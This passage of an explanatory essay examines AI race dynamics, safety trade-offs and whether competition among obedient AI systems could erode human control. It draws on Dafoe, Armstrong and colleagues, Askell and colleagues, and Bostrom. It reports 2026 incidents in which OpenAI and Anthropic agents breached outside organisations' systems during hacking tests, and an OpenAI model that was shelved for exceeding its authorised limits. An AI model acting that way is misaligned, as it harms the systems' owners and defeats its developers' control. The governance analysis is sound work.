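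Dafoe also described ways AI could help citizens. A personal AI adviser might make it easier to follow politics, and better translation might help people organise across languages. Software could also let voters make conditional promises, for example to support a third-party candidate if 40 per cent of the electorate did the same. Even surveillance might be useful for helping countries check that others were keeping an agreement on AI. Dafoe cited cryptographic methods that might let police search data for evidence of crime without reading everyone's private information.

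He thought that good AI political advisers might require nearly human-level AI and so arrive relatively late, and he expected surveillance and cheap autonomous weapons sooner. That order now looks less certain, because millions of people can already ask a chatbot to explain a proposed law. But advice offers little protection against a government that can identify and arrest anyone who acts on it.

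### Which of these harms are really misuse?

Applied to Dafoe's examples, the replacement test, which imagines well-meaning people facing the same incentives, gives mixed results.

| Harm | Would well-meaning replacements probably do the same? | Best description |
|---|---|---|
| Employers replace workers to match rivals' costs | Yes | Structural |
| A few companies dominate because of scale and data | Mostly, unless they also block competitors unfairly | Mainly structural |
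| Governments subsidise champions and cut taxes | Yes, if other governments do | Structural |
| Companies collect ever more personal data | Often, if their rivals profit from it | Partly structural |
| A government tracks and silences its opponents | No | Misuse |
| A dictator orders autonomous weapons to fire on a crowd | No | Misuse |

Inequality is harder to classify because it depends on what governments do about it. A well-meaning government could tax the owners of capital and compensate workers, so a government that declined to would be making a political choice. The structural argument is stronger if capital can easily move abroad, because even a government that wanted to redistribute income might then be unable to raise the money.

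Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledged that someone might erode privacy maliciously, but they did not try to separate malicious cases from non-malicious ones. Dafoe's chapter on domestic politics mixes the two kinds even more.

Even the loss of soldiers' consent as a check on government can begin without a dictator. A democratic government might buy autonomous weapons because its rivals have them or to avoid risking its soldiers' lives. Another well-meaning government would probably do the same, so this step is structural. A later leader who turned the weapons on the public would be misusing them, but by then the army's consent would matter much less. A law against using such weapons at home might preserve part of the check if the leader could not repeal or ignore it.

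## Why would competing developers accept less safety?

In his 2018 agenda, Dafoe worried that developers racing to build very powerful systems would skimp on safety, as Uber's engineers reportedly did before the crash in Tempe.

### When being ahead pays

Dafoe argued that competition over a technology becomes a race when being ahead of rivals brings large rewards. A developer's reward then depends less on how good its system is than on whether the system is better than its rivals' or arrives sooner. This gives competitors strong incentives to sacrifice other things they value, such as safety, transparency, accountability and democracy, for a better chance of being ahead. Dafoe thought safe AI might require developers to be very cautious before deploying an advanced system, and he expected developers in a race to be less cautious than they should be.

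How much safety developers would give up depends partly on what it costs. Dafoe used the term "safety production function" for the amount of safety a developer gets from a given amount of money, computing power, talent or testing time, or from accepting limits on what a system can do. Optimists thought a developer could reliably prevent a catastrophe for 1 to 10 per cent of the cost of building the system. Others put the figure at 10 to 100 per cent. The most pessimistic compared building a safe superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, to landing on the moon without a test launch. They thought safety would cost more than the rest of the project, perhaps much more. Dafoe did not choose between these views, and he included "We don't know" among them.

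Dafoe thought AI would be much harder to govern if the trade-off between safety and performance were steep, or if small improvements in performance brought large rewards. If neither were true, he thought, the world probably wouldn't need radically new institutions. Suppose a company expects to finish a powerful system a month before its rival. If thorough testing takes a week, the company can do it and still finish first. The trade-off would be steep if testing took two years, because the company would lose its lead by doing it.

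He also considered whether incentives might improve by themselves. A few accidents might lead customers, courts and regulators to make carelessness expensive. But this would help only if the early accidents were ones people could recover from.

### A model of the race

Dafoe cited a mathematical model that three of his Oxford colleagues had developed. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

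Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and suppose the leader is ahead by d. Armstrong and colleagues found that if d is smaller than e, the leader chooses s = d/e. They explained this only briefly, but the steps are simple:

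1. If the second team lets the leader win, it gets 1 − e with probability s, which is worth s(1 − e).
2. To win instead, the second team must make up the gap by choosing a safety level just below s − d. Winning this way is worth just under s − d.
3. The second team therefore undercuts the leader if s − d is greater than s(1 − e), which happens when s is greater than d/e.
4. The leader wants to win as safely as possible, so it chooses the highest level that the second team won't undercut, which is d/e.

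If the lead is 0.2, the second team's options are worth the following:

| Leader's safety level | Second team undercuts | Second team lets leader win, e = 0.4 | Second team lets leader win, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.12 | 0 |

With an enmity of 1, the leader can choose a safety level of at most 0.2/1 = 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. With an enmity of 0.4, it can choose 0.2/0.4 = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent.

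The leader would prefer to be safer in both cases. But when enmity is 0.4, the second team is willing to accept a safety level of 0.3 to win, so a leader that chose a safety level above 0.5 would lose to a team with a more dangerous AI. The second team's willingness to cut corners is enough to make the leader cut them, even if the second team never builds anything.

### Information and the number of teams

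Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams are safest when they don't know any team's capability, even their own. They compared this case with teams that know only their own capability and teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give the chances of disaster below if enmity is 1 and capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 2.

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
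| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak has more reason to take risks than a team that doesn't know its own capability. A leader that sees a rival close behind has to cut safety to stay ahead. However, if enmity is low and teams differ little in capability, they may be safer knowing everyone's capability than knowing only their own.

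Adding teams usually increases the danger, except when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. Armstrong and colleagues therefore generally favoured merging teams, building trust between them, and steering research towards methods that offer little reward for taking risks.

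Nobody has measured enmity or safety on these scales, so the percentages are not forecasts. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledged leaving out uncertain information, unequal enmity and the fact that a real race unfolds gradually. They also assumed that one winner builds a transformative AI and that every precaution slows a team down. In practice, some precautions make a product more useful, and customers may avoid a product they think is dangerous.

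Dafoe considered it plausible but unproven that a race is most dangerous when the leader's margin is small. He cited a model by the economist Johannes Hörner in which competition is most intense when the racers are far apart.

### When does safety pay?

Drug companies also profit from being first, but they generally don't race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues thought this was most likely because they bear more of the cost of their failures. Customers avoid products they know are dangerous, courts award damages, and regulators can keep a drug off the market.

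They argued that these pressures were weaker for AI:

- **Markets.** Buyers can't easily judge whether a complex AI system is safe, and sometimes its developer can't either. Many of the people it might harm are not its buyers.
- **Liability.** A company can't pay more than it has. One worth £10 billion loses the same £10 billion whether it causes £20 billion of damage or £2 trillion, so it has too little reason to prevent the larger disaster.
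- **Regulation.** Regulators would need a detailed understanding of the technology, and a company that disliked one country's rules could move to another.

If AI improved very quickly, customers, courts and regulators might all respond too late.

Competing companies might still agree to be careful. Askell and colleagues analysed this as a game in which each company either develops AI responsibly or doesn't. Suppose, for illustration, that one company's payoffs are as follows:

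| | Other company is careful | Other company cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| Be careful | 10 | 0 |
| Cut corners | 8 | 4 |

If the company thinks the other will be careful with probability p, its expected payoff is 10p from being careful and 8p + 4(1 − p) from cutting corners, so being careful is better if p is more than two-thirds. A fine of 2 for cutting corners would lower that threshold to one-third. But if a company that cut corners alone could take the whole market and earn 15 instead of 8, it would do better to cut corners however much it trusted the other, unless the payoffs changed.

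Askell and colleagues identified five factors that affect whether companies cooperate. One is trust, and the other four correspond to the numbers in the table. A company is more likely to cooperate if it gains more when both companies are careful, loses less when it alone is careful, gains less when it alone cuts corners, and loses more when both cut corners. Repeated interaction also helps, because each company can then reward or punish the other's earlier behaviour.

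Askell and colleagues recommended correcting false beliefs about rivals, doing joint research, opening development to outside oversight, and rewarding high standards. They also discussed self-regulation in other industries. The American nuclear industry's own inspection body has a better reputation than a similar programme in the chemical industry, perhaps because a government regulator can punish nuclear companies that ignore the inspectors.

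Their advice to be open seems to conflict with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information increases danger. Companies could reconcile the two by revealing how they test their systems but not how close they are to a breakthrough, though a thorough inspector might learn both. Armstrong and colleagues accepted that secrecy could make trust harder to build.

Askell and colleagues described their paper as an analysis of more pessimistic scenarios, and did not claim that a race to the bottom was inevitable. They noted that companies entering a market late often do better than the first. All three worked at OpenAI, which promised in 2018 that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. OpenAI would decide which rivals qualified. In Armstrong and colleagues' model,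 keeping that promise would reduce both enmity and the number of teams.

### Can talk of a race start one?

Each company's choice depends on what it believes about the other, so how people talk about competition can affect that choice. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, considered the risks of describing AI development as a race as well as the risks of an actual race, including corner-cutting on safety and a greater chance of conflict. One concern is that such talk could start a real race. If it raised enmity from 0.4 to 1 in the example above, the chance of disaster would rise from 50 to 80 per cent with no change in the technology.

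They also thought the talk reflected real events. Companies were competing for a small pool of talented researchers, and China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI.

Both men had attended a workshop in Tokyo in October 2017 on how to avoid an AI race. Rosa, Afanasjeva and Millership, writing for the AI company GoodAI, reported some doubt there about whether a race was bad. Competition can focus effort and bring out the best solutions, so managing a race might be better than avoiding it. One suggestion was to make coming second acceptable, which amounts to reducing enmity. The working assumption was that companies were racing to build better specialised systems, and that a race with a single winner might be 15 years away.

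CNAS (2019), the think tank that published Danzig's report, promoted a Foreign Affairs article that made the warning more explicit. According to the article, the real danger for each country was the perception of a race, rather than falling behind in AI, because that perception could prompt everyone to deploy unsafe systems. Several British experts similarly warned in a Cambridge anthology, Bennett School's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), that the idea of an arms race could become self-fulfilling, according to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*.

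Some people also have an interest in talking this way. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how American technology companies used competition with China to argue against regulation. In 2018, for example, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would make the United States fall behind. It is hard to measure how much this talk changed anyone's behaviour, because the talk and the competition grew together.

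### From norms to an international authority

Dafoe listed political remedies for a race in order of formality: norms, agreements, treaties and institutions. A norm is a shared understanding of which actions are unacceptable and what will happen to anyone who takes them. Norms don't need explicit consent, but they tend to be crude. Treaties can define compliance exactly, but they take more cooperation to achieve.

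He also described four possible international bodies:

- an agency that sets safety standards, so that everyone knows what compliance means;
- an agency that also checks compliance and authorises states to punish violators, in the manner of the World Trade Organization or the International Atomic Energy Agency;
- an agency strong enough to enforce the rules itself;
- an authority that develops the most powerful AI itself and has a monopoly on it.

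Dafoe thought the first was feasible and almost certainly worth pursuing. The last resembles the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for international control of dangerous nuclear activities, which the Soviet Union rejected. An authority that could end a race between great powers would also be powerful enough to abuse its position, and Dafoe asked how to keep it from becoming totalitarian.

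He expected cooperation to be easier when the parties trust one another, agree on what compliance means, can verify it quickly, and risk little if someone cheats. AI fell short on most of these conditions. He was more hopeful that governments would come to see how much they could lose by racing, and he thought relations between China and the West in 2018 were fairly cooperative compared with relations between rivals in other arms races.

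Katzke and Futerman argued in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that the case for racing undermines itself. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, as supporters of a race believe, rivals have reason to go to war to prevent its development, and a hurried developer may lose control of it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes how officials might still race, tolerating a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. Two governments could therefore agree about the danger and still race if neither expected the other to stop.

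*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games in which people acted out possible futures for AI. It reports that races were destabilising and that international cooperation was crucial for reducing catastrophic risks. The games may reveal strategies that a simple model leaves out, but they are weak evidence about real governments because the players had nothing comparable at stake and the lessons are based on the organisers' impressions.

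### What developers did in 2026

In February 2026, the AI company Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This closely resembles the result s = d/e, in which a leader accepts less safety when its lead is smaller. But a change in written policy doesn't show what the company would do in an emergency.

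The following July, however, a group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

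Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. It said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of hacking ability and paused some riskier training for several weeks.

OpenAI went further in September, after more incidents, and paused other training and much of the use of its most capable models until it was confident it had better safeguards, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (2026). Reuters then reported, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), that the company had abandoned the public release of a new model, planned for October, because it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits.

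These decisions count against the simplest version of the theory, in which no company in a close race would stop on its own. They fit better with Dafoe's suggestion that accidents might improve incentives, since both companies acted after alarming incidents that had attracted public attention. The pauses with known lengths lasted only weeks. Meanwhile, competitors kept announcing new models, including Anthropic on 22 September and Google on 30 September. We can't tell how much longer the pauses would have lasted without competition, or whether more careful development would have prevented the incidents.

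Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, called for slower AI progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026). He proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the first step alone, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to match it, the news agency ANI reported. A company loses little by accepting evaluators if its rivals refuse, but it would lose more by slowing down alone. Mark Zuckerberg implied that the whole industry did not need to slow down, although Meta had delayed one of its models over safety concerns, according to ETV Bharat.

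On 29 September, six technology companies signed an accord with Donald Trump on internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit reported that it is voluntary and legally unenforceable. In Dafoe's terms, it is more formal than a norm but much weaker than an agency that could punish violators. Companies that trust one another might keep to it, but it would do little to restrain one that expected a large reward for breaking it.

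Every disaster in Armstrong and colleagues' model comes from an AI that fails. If safety didn't slow teams down, every team would choose full safety (s = 1), and the race would carry no risk of disaster however much the teams disliked one another. The incidents of 2026 also involved systems that did things their developers had not intended. The race in the model is a structural cause of accidents, so the model doesn't show what would happen if rivals competed with systems they could fully control.

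## Did the agendas foresee loss of human control when every AI system obeys?

The agendas only partly foresaw this. Dafoe's 2018 agenda has one sentence about a catastrophe that competition could cause even if humanity avoided misaligned AI, but it does not say that people would lose control of their future. Zwetsloot and Dafoe did not say so in 2019 either. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute, had described a permanent loss of roughly this kind in 2004, though he imagined independent digital minds rather than obedient machines. Dafoe brought these ideas together in 2020 and 2022.

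### One sentence in the 2018 agenda

The last of Dafoe's four sources of catastrophic risk is "systematic value erosion from competition". He thought it could happen "even if we escape the previous three acute risks", one of which was superhuman AI that is not fully aligned with human values. Each actor repeatedly faces a steep trade-off between pursuing its final values, the things it wants for their own sake, and adapting to the competition to gain more power and wealth.

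Suppose a government values its citizens' privacy for its own sake and wants a strong army only to protect them. If a rival improves its military AI by collecting everyone's personal data, the government must give up some privacy or fall behind. Next year the rival may find an advantage in longer working hours or weaker courts. If the government gives up 5 per cent of what remains of what it values each time, no single round looks like a catastrophe, but it keeps 60 per cent after ten rounds and only 8 per cent after fifty.

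Competition threatens a value only when keeping it would greatly weaken an actor's ability to compete. If protecting privacy barely reduced a government's military strength, the government could keep both. Competition also doesn't threaten values that help an actor win. For example, a country that needs skilled engineers has a selfish reason to run good schools.

The rent-seeking contest, a standard economic model, shows how much rivals can spend competing for a prize. Two countries compete for a prize worth 100. If one spends x and the other spends y, the first wins with probability x/(x + y), so its expected gain is 100x/(x + y) − x. It should keep spending until one more unit adds only one unit to its expected prize, which happens when 100y/(x + y)² = 1. Both countries face the same problem, so x = y and each spends 25.

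Two competing countries together use up half the prize, though each would have had the same even chance of winning if they had agreed to spend almost nothing. The waste grows with more competitors, to 80% of the prize with five and 90% with ten. It occurs even though nobody in the model makes a mistake and no machine disobeys. In 2022, Dafoe cited the result for two competitors to estimate the danger of races, but it also illustrates value erosion, because what the countries give up to compete might include privacy or leisure as well as money.

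### Does the sentence assume that AI obeys?

Dafoe's value erosion scenario is compatible with a world in which every AI system is controllable, but he did not specify such a world. Misaligned superhuman AI is one of three risks that humanity has escaped in the scenario, though people might have escaped it by never building superhuman AI. Dafoe also wrote of alignment with human values, which is a different standard from obedience to an operator. A company's AI might obey the company perfectly while helping it to harm everyone else.

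Value erosion is also different from losing control. The actors in Dafoe's sentence still decide what to do, and in principle they could agree to stop competing, as the ten coal-burning towns could agree on a rule. A lasting loss of human control requires something that prevents them from changing course. For example, the people who want change might have become too weak to bring it about, or societies might have come to depend on machines that they can't switch off without serious harm.

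In his list of catastrophes, Dafoe called totalitarianism "robust" and wrote that misaligned AI could lead to extinction or another "permanent loss in value", but he did not say whether value erosion would be reversible. He must have thought it could be very bad, since he included it in the list. The phrase "loss of control" occurs in the agenda only in the title of Danzig's report, which is cited in a footnote about accidents.

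The footnote crediting Daniel Dewey is ambiguous. It directly follows the sentence on value erosion but refers to "the risks", in the plural. Dewey probably proposed the wording or arrangement of the whole list. He is unlikely to have originated the idea, because Bostrom and Dafoe had both published versions of it before 2018.

### The missing research question

Dafoe does not use the term "value erosion" after the introduction, and none of his research questions mentions it. A few later passages touch on parts of the idea.

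Dafoe came closest to describing a loss of human control under obedient AI systems in his discussion of inequality. He suggested that researchers examine an "international welfare race-to-the-bottom", in which countries compete to put the needs of capital first and keep taxes low. This is value erosion in one area of policy, since governments that care about their citizens' welfare sacrifice some of it to keep companies from leaving. He proposed studying it for "slow scenarios", in which other transformative forms of AI are still decades away.

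In his section on races, he counted democracy among the things that competitors might sacrifice. His questions there concerned how dangerous races are, how a leader might keep its lead, and which states might form coalitions. He asked how much risk a race would create through its effects on safety, but not how much democracy competitors would sacrifice.

In his chapter on values and principles, Dafoe asked whether people can anticipate how their values are changing, and whether some principles could "learn with us" and prevent large mistakes. He listed demographics, secularisation, globalisation, liberalism, nationalism and inequality as long-term trends that might affect what people want, but he did not list competition.

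His chapter on institutions also comes close to describing this problem. He wanted governing institutions to resist "drift and hijacking", and he named totalitarian capture and the tyranny of the majority as the two extremes to avoid. He listed safeguards including elections, independent courts and the division of power. These restrain people inside a political system, but the leaders of a country with excellent courts may still feel that they have to match a ruthless neighbour.

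Dafoe's summary of AI safety includes instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with many different goals would all have reasons to acquire power and resources. Value erosion applies similar reasoning to companies and states, though Dafoe did not point out the parallel. An actor that wants to do good still needs power to do it, and pursuing that power may gradually crowd out the actor's original aim.

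### Rivals at machine speed

Zwetsloot and Dafoe came closest to the subject in their 2019 article when they quoted Robert Work's view that rivals "operating at machine speed" could push the United States into using autonomous weapons. In that remark, Work gave no reason to want them for their own sake.

Speed alone could push people out of decisions. Suppose an air-defence crew needs ten seconds to approve each shot, while a machine can choose a target and fire in half a second. Waiting for approval slows the weapon down, so a commander facing an automated enemy has a strong reason to stop requiring it. The commander could still switch the weapon off, but would then probably lose.

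Zwetsloot and Dafoe used Work's remark to make the narrower point that safety was a political challenge as well as a technical one. They worried that rivalry would make states accept unreliable weapons. Better engineering would reduce that danger, but they did not add that it would also increase the pressure to remove the crew, since a reliable machine is easier to trust on its own.

At worst, the example leads to an operational loss of control, as in the crises that escalate faster than governments can manage. An army could return authority to its officers once the fighting stopped, provided its rivals did the same. The loss would last only if the same pressure continued in peacetime and extended well beyond weapons.

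Zwetsloot and Dafoe were also fairly hopeful about cooperation. They ended by citing the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences, and the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, as cases where nations held off the unintended effects of new technology, at least for a while. Their remedy depends on governments being able to make and enforce agreements, an ability that a lasting loss of control would take away.

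### Competition as natural selection

Bostrom had already described how a loss might become permanent. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), he disputed the idea that evolution tends to produce ever more worthwhile forms of life. He imagined a future in which people can copy human minds into computers and the copies compete for resources with one another and with AI. Minds that spend everything on surviving and multiplying gradually take over from those that spend part of their resources on whatever makes their lives worth living.

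In one scenario, the minds find it efficient to hand more and more of their thinking to specialised modules, and the eventual result may be a highly productive economy in which nobody is conscious. In a second scenario, conscious experience remains but consists of work, because art, humour and play were unprofitable and have disappeared.

The process can work through small differences in growth. Suppose two societies start with equal wealth. The first spends some of it on the good life and grows by 2 per cent a year, while the second spends nothing on the good life and grows by 3 per cent.

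| Years | First society's wealth | Second society's wealth | First society's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 100 | 7 | 19 | 27% |
| 200 | 52 | 369 | 12% |
| 300 | 380 | 7,098 | 5% |

The first society is 380 times richer than when it started, so it might not mind its small share. The share matters if the second, richer society can conquer it, write the rules for both, or outbid it for land and energy. The first society would then have to imitate the second or lose its independence, and either outcome would erode its values.

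Dafoe's 2018 sentence describes imitation, in which actors adapt and might later change their minds. Bostrom's essay describes a takeover, in which actors with other values dwindle, and later regret is no help if nobody with the power to act feels it. Bostrom therefore argued that under some conditions the only remedy would be a singleton, his term for a world order with a single decision-making authority at the highest level. It could be a democratic world government, and it would need to change the conditions under which different kinds of mind succeed.

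Dafoe had published his own theory of selection before he worked on AI governance. *On Technological Determinism* (2015) is about how far technology shapes society regardless of what people want. Dafoe argued that military and economic competition limits which combinations of technology and institutions can last, a view he called "military-economic adaptationism". People may try many arrangements, but countries whose arrangements leave them poor or weak tend to lose territory and influence, or to copy more successful ones.

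For example, American warships forced Japan to open its ports in the 1850s. Within about 25 years, Japan's leaders had introduced conscription and ended the samurai's hereditary incomes, although many of those leaders were samurai themselves. They chose these reforms, but foreign power had made the alternatives look very dangerous.

The theory concerns technology in general and does not depend on whether machines obey. It holds that human control depends on the timescale, because people can decide a great deal from year to year while competition narrows what survives over centuries. The theory would have provided a mechanism for value erosion, but Dafoe did not cite the article in the 2018 agenda.

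He did recommend Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), including its eleventh chapter, on "multipolar" scenarios, in which many powers continue to compete after the arrival of superhuman AI. Bostrom compared human workers to American horses, whose numbers fell from about 26 million in 1915 to 2 million by the early 1950s as machines replaced them. Unlike horses, people can own capital, so they might live well even if nobody needed their work. That would require machines that serve their owners, or at least respect their property. Bostrom also feared that competition might eliminate conscious minds altogether, leaving a rich society that he compared to "a Disneyland without children".

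The economist Robin Hanson examined a world of this kind in *The Age of Em* (2016). His "ems" are computer emulations of particular human brains. Companies can copy a good worker cheaply, so wages fall to about what it costs to run an em. Ordinary humans can't compete, so they retire, though those with investments may be rich. Hanson mainly tried to predict how such a society would function, and he was less inclined than Bostrom to treat it as a disaster. The ems that outcompete biological humans in his book are people with purposes of their own, not AI systems under human control.

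### Other agendas of 2018 and 2019

Danzig's *Technology Roulette* (2018) is closer to the Lawfare article than to Bostrom's essay, because it concerns episodes from which militaries might recover. Danzig observed that even the Pentagon's supporters of human control concede that it is impossible when a response must be instant. Dafoe later quoted that remark beside a 2016 prediction by LaPointe and Levin that no country would remain a military superpower in the next century without superior autonomous capabilities. Together, the two remarks suggest that a great power may have to choose between its status and human control of its fastest weapons.

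*Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2018), by Bostrom, Dafoe and Carrick Flynn, looks further ahead, to the features that good policy should have in a world with superintelligent AI. One is "conditional stabilization", the ability to impose strong global controls if nothing less would prevent a disaster. Another is a population policy. People could copy digital minds very quickly, so the paper calls for coordinated decisions about which new minds to create, to prevent unlimited reproduction from using up everyone's resources. Bostrom had raised a similar worry in 2004.

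In his agenda, Dafoe listed conditional stabilization among the paper's recommendations but left out the population policy. He also saw a conflict between security and autonomy, the two principles he considered crucial. Any world authority strong enough to end a race would raise that conflict.

Eric Drexler, another researcher at the institute, published *Reframing Superintelligence* in 2019. He argued that superhuman AI might consist of many specialised services rather than a single agent with its own goals. One service might design a chip and another might test it, while people decided what to build. His report makes it more plausible to assume that people can control AI, and Dafoe had cited the work in progress as one approach to limiting what AI systems can do. But Drexler concentrated on how people could build and direct such services, and gave less attention to whether competition would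 leave people enough time to do so.

Jesse Clifton's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2019) is probably the closest treatment from the period of conflict between obedient AI systems. It proposed research on preventing catastrophic failures of cooperation between powerful AI systems or the actors using them, including destructive conflict, coercion, and social dilemmas that destroy value over long periods. Two systems could each serve their owners faithfully and still fight, for example because neither believes the other's threats or promises. But Clifton was mainly concerned with the damage from such failures, not the gradual disappearance of human influence.

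Several of these works contain little about one or more of the table's questions, so some entries are matters of judgement.

| Text | Date | Do people control the AI systems? | Does competition cause the harm? | Kind of loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, *The Future of Human Evolution* | 2004 | No, digital minds act for themselves | Yes | Lasting |
| Bostrom, *Superintelligence*, chapter 11 | 2014 | In some scenarios | Yes | Lasting in the worst scenarios |
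| Dafoe, *On Technological Determinism* | 2015 | Outside its subject | Yes | Narrower choices over the long run |
| Hanson | 2016 | No, ems act for themselves | Yes | Probably lasting, though some humans stay rich |
| Danzig | 2018 | No | Partly | Operational |
| Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn | 2018 | A goal rather than an assumption | One cause among several | Lasting |
| Dafoe, agenda, on value erosion | August 2018 | Possibly | Yes | Erosion of values, with no claim about control |
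| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | February 2019 | Not reliably | Yes | Operational at most |
| Drexler | 2019 | Largely | A secondary concern | Neither is the main subject |
| Clifton | 2019 | Possibly | Yes, with failures of bargaining | Lasting damage, not mainly a loss of control |
| Dafoe, chapter on AI governance | 2022 | Possibly, since he treats control as a separate problem | Yes | Lasting, through locked-in values |

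None of these works clearly describes competition causing a lasting loss of human control while AI remains controllable. Those that describe a lasting loss most vividly involve digital minds competing on their own behalf, while those about practical military control mostly predict that systems will fail. Dafoe's 2018 sentence falls between the two groups but is too short to connect them.

### The fuller versions of 2020 and 2022

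By 2020, Dafoe had shortened the name to "value erosion" and explained it as a generalisation of the race to cut corners on safety, in which any human value could suffer if it conflicted with winning. He suggested that global economic competition might already be eroding privacy, relative equality and markets without monopolies. In the long run, he thought, competition might lead to the spread of countries, companies or autonomous AI systems that "lock in" bad values, making those values very hard to change.

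Dafoe went further in a chapter he wrote in May 2022 for *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*. He called the danger of cutting corners in a race a "structural risk", citing the Lawfare article, and presented value erosion as the general form of that danger. He had kept structural risk and value erosion separate in 2018 and 2019. Once he joined them, structural risk covered the most extreme danger on his original list as well as wars and lost jobs.

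His example came from notes Mark Zuckerberg prepared for an appearance before Congress. If anyone proposed breaking up Facebook, Zuckerberg planned to reply that doing so would strengthen Chinese companies. Americans who value competitive domestic markets would then have to weigh them against rivalry with China. Because Facebook stood to benefit from this argument, the notes are better evidence that companies use it than that it is correct.

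Dafoe also wrote that ungoverned military and economic competition could pull humanity's future towards whatever is most adaptive rather than towards what is good. The process might end in a lasting "lock-in of impoverished values and forms of life", a permanence that was missing in 2018. He cited Bostrom's 2004 essay for this, and elsewhere in the chapter he named Hanson's book and a 2019 essay by Paul Christiano as accounts of something similar.

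The chapter includes the objection that history seems to count against value erosion, because people's lives have improved while technology and competition have long been increasing. Those who make this argument often give much of the credit to the intentions of particular leaders, such as the founders of the United States.

Dafoe replied that earlier technological revolutions did not always help people, and that life did not obviously improve after the invention of farming. Industrial machinery made workers more productive, and later economies rewarded countries with educated and free citizens, so states that wanted wealth and power had reasons to treat people well. AI might reverse that trend if it replaced human labour more than it assisted workers, and if governments came to need less support from their citizens.

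In this reply, Dafoe moved from values to power. The change he had in mind included rulers no longer needing soldiers and employers no longer needing workers. If both happened, people would have less influence even if every machine obeyed its owner. But Dafoe made the claim conditional, and he did not call the outcome a loss of human control.

He used "control" mainly for the problem of making an advanced AI do what people intend, which he listed as a separate risk. But he compared it to the older political problem of controlling armies, companies and parties, for which societies have only patchwork solutions. He expected the two problems to become entangled as AI gave such organisations more power. For example, obedient AI could make a company that already evades regulators harder to control.

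### Why was the first version so short?

Dafoe warned in the agenda's preface that some sentences summarised a large body of thought and that he had left many connections unstated. He referred readers who wanted more to the references, and the book he recommended first contains Bostrom's chapter on multipolar scenarios. This explains why he wrote only one sentence about value erosion in the introduction, but not why he asked no questions about it later, when he asked dozens about less extreme risks.

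His audience is a poor explanation, because people who prioritize extreme stakes would have been unusually willing to read about the loss of everything humanity values. A different readership may explain the omission in the Lawfare article, but that is only an inference.

Urgency seems more important, though this is also an inference. Dafoe called the first three risks "acute", which implies that the fourth was slower. In the preface, he gave time-sensitivity as one reason for studying risks more than opportunities, and the same reasoning would favour studying sudden war over gradual erosion. He also didn't include value erosion among the four dangers he named in his interview with Wiblin and Harris three months earlier. There he was explaining what existing AI could do, so a danger that might take generations would not have helped him persuade sceptics.

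The agenda's structure may also have mattered. Dafoe divided its political questions among domestic politics, the world economy and international security, and value erosion belongs to all three. Value erosion is also hard to study. Researchers can count missiles or estimate wages, but to tell whether competition has made a society care less about privacy, they need a long record and some way to rule out other causes.

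Dafoe's later comments support some of these explanations. In 2022, he wrote that the literature, like most of his own discussion, concentrated on catastrophic accidents, and that the mechanisms of value erosion needed much more work. He thought the slow pace of value erosion might make it easier to notice and manage than a sudden disaster, but might also keep people from paying enough attention in time. He wrote this four years after the agenda, so it is only indirect evidence of what he was thinking in 2018. The first draft, from July 2017, would be better evidence. If it contains the chapters but not the list of four risks, Dafoe may have added value erosion to the introduction after writing most of his questions.

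## Does competition among controllable systems lead to loss of human control?

It could, but only if rivals fail for a long time to agree on limits, and if something then stops people from taking back the authority they have given to machines. Dafoe's 2018 sentence on value erosion contains the beginning of an argument for this outcome, and other writers later supplied most of the rest. The full argument has five steps:

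1. Actors that adapt to competition gain power over those that don't.
2. As AI improves, keeping people in decisions becomes a competitive disadvantage.
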